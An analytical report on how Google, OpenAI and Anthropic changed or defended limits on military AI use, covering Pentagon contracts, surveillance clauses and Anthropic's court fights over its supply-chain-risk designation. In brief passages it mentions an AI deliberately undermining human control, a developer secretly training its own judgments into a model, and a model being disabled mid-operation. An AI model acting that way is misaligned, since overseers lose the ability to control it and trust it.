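On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its *AI Principles* with a shorter version that has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table pairs each part of the 2018 pledge with the closest passage in the new text.

| 2018 pledge | Closest wording in 2025 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No technology likely to cause overall harm | Build where "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | Much the same weighing, now stated as an aim |
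| No weapons | None | Nothing |
| No surveillance that violates accepted norms | "Promoting privacy and security" | A general aim that does not mention surveillance |
| No technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight and due diligence to align with those principles | The same principles, without a ban |
| No AI for weapons, but other military work continues | None | Neither the promise nor the list of permitted fields |

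The first clause lost the least, because it had always called for weighing benefits against risks. Part of the fourth survives, since Google still measures its work against international law. Google dropped the clauses on weapons and surveillance, which had done the most to limit sales to armed forces and intelligence agencies.

*Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the change, mentions neither weapons nor surveillance. It gives two reasons for the update. The first is that AI has become a general-purpose technology that countless organizations use, and bodies such as the G7 have published common principles for it. The second is "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Google argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The post adds that Google's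 product policies and terms of use still contain prohibitions.

The geopolitical reason is partly convincing. Maven showed that the US military would get AI without Google, and someone who wants democracies to have the best AI could reasonably want Google's engineers to help. But the 2018 text already allowed much work with democratic armed forces. Competition might explain why Google wanted to add weapons to that work. It is a much weaker explanation for why the company dropped its promise not to build AI for surveillance that breaks international norms, which a democracy should rarely need.

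Nolan (2026) writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's stance had been shifting gradually in ways that alarmed critics. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that people who build general-purpose technology do not expect to end up working for a defense contractor.

Google made its safety framework more demanding on the same day. According to the announcement, the update added recommendations on where security against model theft matters most, a procedure to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities in deployed systems, and an approach to the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The weapons pledge had been part of the company's principles, not the framework, so Google could delete it without changing a capability threshold.

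### The Pentagon agreements

Five months later, on July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) announced contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with intended uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements also provided for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

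GenAI.mil, an internal Pentagon platform running on Google's Gemini, grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the platform on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

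While Google and the Pentagon were negotiating a classified agreement, Woo, a reporter at The Information, wrote that they were discussing a deal that would allow all lawful uses and that Google had proposed additional language to prevent some of them. They signed on April 27, 2026, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed to Bloomberg that the deal covers classified work. Google confirmed that it had amended its existing contract and was giving the Pentagon access to its models through a programming interface. On May 1 the Pentagon listed Google among eight companies with agreements for its classified networks. In July, US Senator Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released virtually no details of what those agreements contain.

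The evidence for the terms is weaker than the evidence for the deal. They come mainly from The Information, whose account Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarizes:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", which is an any-lawful-use clause.
- The parties agree that the AI is "not intended for, and should not be used for" two purposes. One is mass surveillance at home. The other is autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, without appropriate human oversight and control.
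- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The account is probably right, although the Pentagon declined to comment to Reuters and Biddle's collection does not yet include Google's classified paperwork. A source confirmed the lawful-use term to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026), and Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly described the same lack of a veto and the same duty to modify filters.

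If so, the terms protect much less than the 2018 pledge did. Google once excluded weapons altogether, whereas the contract's objection covers only autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. The sentence also leaves unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance. If it does, mass surveillance under human supervision would be acceptable. Nolan reports that, according to experts, the sentence does not create an enforceable obligation for the Pentagon to respect either limit.

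That leaves the law itself as the limit. According to experts in Nolan's article, the law lets US agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI combine it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance of Americans. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Google would have to remove a technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. It is unclear from the reported terms whether Google could have to remove even the safeguards against misuse that its own safety framework calls for.

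Google says the arrangement is a responsible way to support national security because it gives the Pentagon access to commercial models on industry-standard terms. It says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon says it has no interest in either use but wants to be free to use AI for any lawful purpose.

Google still turns down some military work. Tom's Hardware relays a report that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. In its 2025 announcement, Google said it would consider whether a project needs custom research or only widely available technology. Custom drone software falls in the first category and access to a general model in the second. But the distinction concerns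 how closely Google is involved, and a general model can also help select targets.

### Whether the contracts caused the change

The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that Google dropped the pledge to win Pentagon business. The company had expected large revenues from Maven in 2018, it cited national security in its 2025 announcement, and a contract followed within months. The pledge would also have been very hard to keep under the later deals, because a company that cannot veto how the military uses its models cannot guarantee that nobody will build them into a weapon.

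This evidence shows that deleting the clause made the contracts easier to sign, but not that Google deleted it for that reason. The contract papers Biddle describes come from deals signed in July 2025 and later amendments, so they are weak evidence of what Google's leaders intended in February. Internal memos from the months before the change would be much better evidence, as would signs that negotiations had already begun. Google could have had both its stated reasons and a commercial motive, since a company that believes democracies need its AI will also want to sell it to them.

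Google wrote the pledge and withdrew it without needing the consent of any government, customer or regulator. Google (2026), a February progress report, says that the principles as updated in 2025 still guide the company's work.

Only its employees had ever forced Google to change course, and by 2026 they had less leverage. Nearly 600 signed an open letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand, compared with several thousand in 2018. Nolan's sources cite layoffs and Google's decision after Maven to shut down many internal mailing lists, which made organizing harder. A DeepMind researcher said many staff did not know about the deal. Google could also point out that competitors had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing them.

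Some employees left instead. A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts, according to Collins (2026) in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Two more researchers left in October, and others were reportedly preparing to follow, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

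## OpenAI's military ban and its Pentagon contracts

OpenAI also had a public rule against military work, which it dropped in January 2024, about a year before Google dropped its own. OpenAI's rule was part of its usage policy and restricted its customers, including militaries, whereas Google had promised to restrict itself. Two years after dropping the rule, OpenAI agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It published several clauses of the agreement, so outsiders can compare the limits it announced with some of the wording it signed.

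### The change of January 10, 2024

Until that day, OpenAI barred customers from any "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy dropped the words "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported, but still barred customers from using the service "to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons". The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records only that the company made the policy clearer and gave more guidance for each service.

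OpenAI at first said it had rewritten the policy to make it more readable. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that a principle like "Don't harm others" is broad but easy to grasp. He later added that the company wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told Naval Technology that the tools would help secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and that it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024) reports that the company had also held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. According to Futurism, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said many people thought the company's "blanket prohibition on military" ruled out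 projects like these.

These are good reasons to change the policy, but they don't explain why OpenAI changed it so much. The company could have made exceptions for defensive cybersecurity and veterans' health and kept the rest of the ban.

The narrower wording allowed military work that does not involve building or using weapons. The Intercept gave writing code and processing procurement orders as examples. It also noted that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supports US combat operations, had discussed using ChatGPT to help its analysts. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought OpenAI could now support "operational infrastructures" as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. She considered that distinction disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

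Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but he said that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to injure people or destroy property. Taken literally, this still excluded much of what armies do. The rule was harder to apply when a model's output led to an injury only after several people had acted on it, as with the drone footage in Project Maven.

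Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, saw a more general change, from a policy that named the forbidden activities to one that emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. Complying with the law would still allow much of warfare.

The old ban may have had little effect. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and custom chatbots on its site suggested that military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

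### From cybersecurity to classified networks

Some of OpenAI's early government work was not for combat. In a later statement on national security, OpenAI mentioned the DARPA project, a research partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and a US aid agency that used ChatGPT to reduce paperwork.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, to improve defenses against hostile drones. The project brought OpenAI's models much closer to combat, because software that helps soldiers detect and respond to a drone is part of a weapons system. OpenAI could still argue that the project complied with its usage policy because the targets were machines and the purpose was to protect people.

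OpenAI signed its share of the Pentagon's 2025 prototype contracts in mid-June, a month before the public announcement, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Poulson found that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million of the $200 million ceiling. A separate contract to train staff at US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, was worth $3.5 million.

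In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for changes to the main contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the document under which OpenAI would supply "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon wrote this draft, OpenAI rejected the language, and the signed contract does not contain it.

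A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A Pentagon spokesperson eventually said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The version dated February 27 has the same heading for mission models, but the government blacked out the text below it.

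OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon later supported it, so it is probably true. But even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon wanted models that seldom refuse. Refusals also help prevent models from assisting with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a contract for such models could have weakened safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework depends on.

### What OpenAI signed in February 2026

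On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, listed OpenAI's own three red lines and quoted some of the contract. The table compares them.

| Limit OpenAI announced | Contract wording it published | Where the underlying rules come from |
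|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Law, regulation and Pentagon policy, including a 2023 directive |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with the listed authorities | The Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives |
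| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over decisions that require human approval "under the same authorities" | The same sources as for autonomous weapons |

These limits qualify an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". According to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026), a State Department official also described the contract as permitting "all lawful use". None of the published clauses refers to OpenAI's capability thresholds.

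OpenAI announced unconditional prohibitions, but the contract wording is conditional. The weapons clause applies only where an existing rule requires human control. The 2023 directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. A weapon that meets this standard could fall outside the clause even if it selects its own targets. On surveillance, EFF points out that nobody has defined "unconstrained".

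The government can also change some of the underlying rules more easily than others. Congress would have to amend the statutes, but the president can replace the executive order and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part, because it gives the date of the weapons directive but does not tie the other rules to any date. When people asked about this online, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that by "applicable law" the company meant the law at the time of signing.

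### The safeguards OpenAI operates

OpenAI argues that contract wording is only one layer of protection, and that it has a "safety stack" that other developers lack in their national security work. It says it will not give the Pentagon models without safety training or with their guardrails switched off. It runs the models in the cloud with classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. It says it can update these classifiers and use them to check independently that the Pentagon is respecting the limits. If so, OpenAI would see more than developers normally do in classified deployments.

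OpenAI's argument about weapons relies on cloud deployment. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, such as a drone, and that its agreement does not allow models to be deployed there. This argument covers weapons that lose contact with their operators, but it is less persuasive for a weapon with a working data link, which could take instructions from a model in the cloud, or for a cloud model that picks targets for missiles.

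OpenAI also promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The contract papers that Biddle describes show that these engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which direct US military operations. They may notice misuse there, but their contractual job is to help the military use the system. The government blacked out the papers' entire "System Oversight" section, which might describe what the safety researchers can do.

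### The surveillance amendment

In its February 28 post, OpenAI said it was confident that its agreement could not lead to mass surveillance of Americans. Critics soon said the agreement left a gap for purchased data, which experts also see in Google's terms. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US law does not currently stop the government from analyzing such data with AI. The original contract mentioned only "private information", which would have left out location records, web browsing data and financial information bought from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

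OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. On March 2, OpenAI published two additions to it. The main one bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. The other records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". When Axios reported the new wording, the two sides had agreed on it but not yet formally signed it.

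OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that the military's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Cyber Command contract, which was active at the time, does not contradict this assurance because Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but it has shared a commander with the NSA. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, calls the exclusion meaningful but asks whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the Pentagon run its searches.

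Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

### One request under both versions

Suppose an Army command guards a base in Texas and suspects that foreign government agents are watching it. The command buys six months of phone location data for the surrounding county from a commercial broker. An analyst asks an OpenAI model to list every phone that stopped near the fence more than five times and to infer where each owner lives and works. Most of the phones belong to Americans.

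The command is not an intelligence agency, so the NSA exclusion does not apply. The February wording probably allows the request. The Pentagon could argue that data for sale to any buyer is not "private information". It could also argue that the monitoring is not "unconstrained", since it has a foreign intelligence purpose and covers one county for six months.

Under the March wording, the command can no longer defend itself by saying it bought the data, and an ordinary reader would say it is tracking Americans. The Pentagon's lawyers could reply that the command was looking for foreign agents and picked up Americans only incidentally. The government has often justified gathering Americans' data this way. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent were American, that would be nearly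 a million people, and the government could still say it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

The lawyers might also argue that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data that the government already has. According to Laperruque, the government has used this argument for more than a decade to defend its searches of intercepted communications. The argument is weaker here because the amendment covers the "use" of commercial data as well as its purchase. The argument about incidental results is harder to answer because OpenAI has published no definition of "intentionally" or "deliberately".

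Now suppose the analyst learns that one of the phones belongs to an American citizen and asks for a record of everywhere she went. The March wording seems to forbid deliberately tracking a known American through purchased data, so the amendment would probably stop this request, but perhaps not the earlier broad search that turned up her phone.

### Testing both positions

OpenAI's best argument is that a safeguard can prevent a violation, while a contract usually provides a remedy only afterwards. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law, supports this in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company in a dispute must usually keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard procurement rules, so OpenAI would have only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI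 says it could terminate the contract, but by then the violation would already have happened. Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection.

In the Texas case, a classifier could block the request even if the Pentagon's lawyers approved it. But the classifier would have to recognize the problem from the request alone, and a table of device numbers and coordinates doesn't show who owns the phones or what legal authority the analyst has. If the classifier did block the request, the Pentagon could reply that the contract allowed the use because it was lawful. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail, and the published clauses don't settle this. The Pentagon's position is fairly clear, since a January 2026 directive calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

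OpenAI says it retains full control over its safeguards. But Altman told his staff he hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and that he expected at least one competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. This suggests that the safeguards depend partly on OpenAI's bargaining power, which would shrink if a competitor built a better model.

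The critics' best argument is that a limit defined by current law adds nothing when the law changes. They are right if the contract follows the law as it changes, because the Pentagon could then do anything that became legal. OpenAI maintains that the contract applies the law as it stood in February 2026, in which case the limits would start to matter once the government loosened the rules. A sentence fixing that date for every law and policy listed would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published one.

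Even if the law is frozen, the government still interprets it. Tillipman argues that by defining its limits through existing law, OpenAI in effect left the Pentagon to interpret them, whereas Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. Laperruque notes that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision for business records. It has also never disclosed why it thinks buying location data is constitutional. A new secret interpretation could expand what the Pentagon may do without any change to a statute, and this seems a more serious problem for OpenAI than a change in the law.

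The objection is weaker against the March amendment, which restricts a use of purchased data that, according to Jain, the law permits. The contract probably goes further than the law there, unless the opening phrase "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to what is already illegal. Tillipman leans toward that narrower reading. One reason to doubt it is that it would make the reference to purchased data nearly pointless. A court would need the whole contract to decide, and The Intercept (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had released only parts of it.

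### OpenAI's rules since the agreement

In July 2026, OpenAI published principles for its national security work. They come closer to covering the Texas search because they rule out unauthorized or unconstrained domestic "analysis" of people's data as well as its collection. Most cases still depend on what counts as "unconstrained".

The principles are looser on weapons than the flat limit that OpenAI announced in February. They allow systems that select and attack targets if people have exercised appropriate judgment beforehand, for example by deciding the type of target, the area and the length of the operation. Uses related to targeting need closer review, but OpenAI does not exclude them or offensive operations. It also accepts that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in some highly sensitive settings, which is hard to reconcile with its February claim that it could verify compliance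 independently.

OpenAI's current usage policy, in force since November 20, 2026, still bars customers from developing, procuring or using weapons, and it requires OpenAI's approval for any national security, intelligence or police use. But OpenAI can agree in writing to exempt a particular partner from some restrictions. The weapons ban that remained after the 2024 rewrite is therefore a default for the general public, and OpenAI can negotiate different terms with a government.

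Caroline Zier, who previously worked at the Pentagon, now leads OpenAI's work on limits to military use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In its principles, OpenAI compares its future decisions on government uses to case law that will build up over time. Courts generally publish their rulings, but OpenAI has committed only to sharing its precedents internally.

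## Anthropic's refusal and the two court rulings

By January 2026, Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to do many things that it forbade its ordinary customers to do. Its terms for defense work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of two lawsuits that Anthropic filed in March. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

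Anthropic had been willing to do military work. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, since March 2025. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting the company before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 Anthropic received one of the Pentagon's four prototype contracts. The court found nothing in the government's records from before March 2, 2026, that identified the company as a supply chain risk.

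Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who also negotiated with OpenAI. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

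A capability threshold applies when a model becomes too capable, whereas Anthropic's argument about weapons was that Claude was not capable enough. A better model could remove that objection, but it would make the one about surveillance more pressing. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would betray the purpose for which it was founded, so its reasons for refusing were not only technical.

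### From the directive to the designation

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, made the demand general policy in a strategy memo, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". OpenAI and, reportedly, Google later accepted such clauses.

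Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The court relied on an account of the meeting by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defense.

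The two threats are hard to reconcile. Compelling a company to supply more of its product makes little sense if the fear is that the company will sabotage that product. The Pentagon could still consistently call Anthropic both important and unreliable, because a customer can depend on a supplier it does not trust.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

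The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a defense contractor from using Claude to answer customer emails.

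The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it did not receive the determination under the second law until March 19. Within days of the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

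On the morning of March 4, Michael also sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The email suggests that the Pentagon still wanted Claude and may have seen the designation partly as leverage, though it could also have been a last attempt to avoid losing a useful supplier.

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, the same month as the ultimatum, and made its commitment to pause development conditional. There is no good evidence that this was a concession to the Pentagon. The San Francisco court reconstructed the negotiations from the emails, and its order does not mention the framework. The Pentagon's demand was about the terms that bound it as a customer, so weakening a promise about Anthropic's own development would not have met that demand.

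### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon never argued that it needed to spy on Americans or use weapons without human control. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted to do neither and that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the two bans would rarely have stopped anything the Pentagon planned to do.

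The Pentagon objected to a supplier that could dispute particular cases. In a court declaration, Michael described a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said that officials would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, and the San Francisco court treated it as an offer to allow exceptions. To the Pentagon, it meant that an officer might have to phone a supplier during an operation and wait for an answer.

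The Pentagon's best evidence was Michael's written account of an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He said the episode made officials doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the later appeals ruling at length, Anthropic gave the court press accounts identifying the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

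Anthropic suggested that the exchange was a misunderstanding, and neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Still, a commander who hears that a supplier is asking about an operation has some reason to worry about the next operation.

The Pentagon also argued that contract terms could not reassure it, because nobody can read a model's intentions from its code and the developer trains each new version. In its view, even if Anthropic signed an any-lawful-use clause, it could train its own moral judgments into the next version without telling anyone. Michael also warned at first that the company might disable Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that claim, since Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

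Contractors build Claude into the products they sell to the military, so the Pentagon thought ending Anthropic's own contract would not be enough. It said it needed a measure that would reach subcontractors too.

Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, makes a moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on, because this creates uncertainty for operations.

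The argument from uncertainty is a good reason to replace Claude in military systems but a poor reason for the rest of what the government did. The president's order covered agencies with no role in national security, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and the government admitted in court that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

### Two laws with different definitions

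The two cases went to different courts because the two procurement laws have different rules on judicial review. Anthropic challenged the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the president's order, and Hegseth's post in the federal trial court in San Francisco. Challenges under the newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, can only go to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The table compares the outcomes, using the San Francisco order and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

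| | San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin | September 25, 2026, Judges Katsas and Rao, with Judge Henderson dissenting |
| Law | § 3252, which Congress drafted in 2010 | § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
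| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" a system | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Actions under review | The president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No retaliation |
| Notice to Anthropic | Due before the designation | Notice and a hearing afterwards were enough |
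| Result | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld |

The 2018 law is broader on the two points that mattered most. It does not require a supplier to be an adversary, and its term "manipulate" can describe many things that "subvert" cannot. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions under the narrower definition. So both rulings can be right about what their statutes mean. They are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, where the wording of the statutes matters much less.

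To exclude a supplier under either law, the head of the Pentagon must find in writing that doing so is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Lin had already temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. In August she issued a final ruling in Anthropic's favor on most of its claims.

Lin's central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government argued that the dispute was a contract negotiation and involved no speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had publicly argued about the proper limits on the government's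 use of AI, which is a matter of public concern whether or not a contract is also at stake.

The government did not contest the deterrent effect. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about associating with it. The company estimated that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

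Lin relied on the government's own statements to determine its motive. In a post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had escalated from a manageable business negotiation to an unacceptable threat, and cited an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one cause.

The burden then moved to the government, which had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. It said that it would have, and pointed out that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years without any punishment until he rejected the contract term. Lin had several answers:

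- Anthropic had imposed the same limits for two years, during which the government gave it high-level clearances and consistent praise.
- Officials first raised the possibility of a designation after the dispute had reached the newspapers.
- The government said it feared that Anthropic would secretly alter its models regardless of any contract. If so, signing the clause would not have spared the company, and its refusal to sign could not explain the designation.

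The last of these answers is clever but not decisive. The Pentagon could say that it learned something about Anthropic's character from the refusal, and that a company willing to sign would have seemed less likely to tamper with its models. The timing is weak evidence too, since Amodei refused the clause and criticized it in the same public statement, two days after Hegseth had set out the consequences of refusing. Michael's memo is much better evidence, because he gave what Anthropic had told the press as one cause of the increased risk. But he gave other causes as well, including the contract terms and the questions about the overseas operation.

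Lin also ruled that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under § 3252. She read the law as covering covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and many technology suppliers could slip something unwanted into an update. In her view, Anthropic was unique only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

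The procedure was also defective. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure would do, but the record contained no discussion of one, and his letters to Congress left out the explanation the law requires. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said a reorganization had given his office the task.

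Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Michael's memo came one business day after Hegseth had announced the result it was supposed to support. The main danger Michael described also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but by March 24 he was worried only about future versions. Meanwhile, senior White House officials were discussing how the government could work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to press reports the National Security Agency had begun using it.

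Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She relied heavily on an August 18 decision by the D.C. Circuit, which held that the Pentagon may not label a company a "Chinese military company" without advance notice unless it can show a particular need for urgency.

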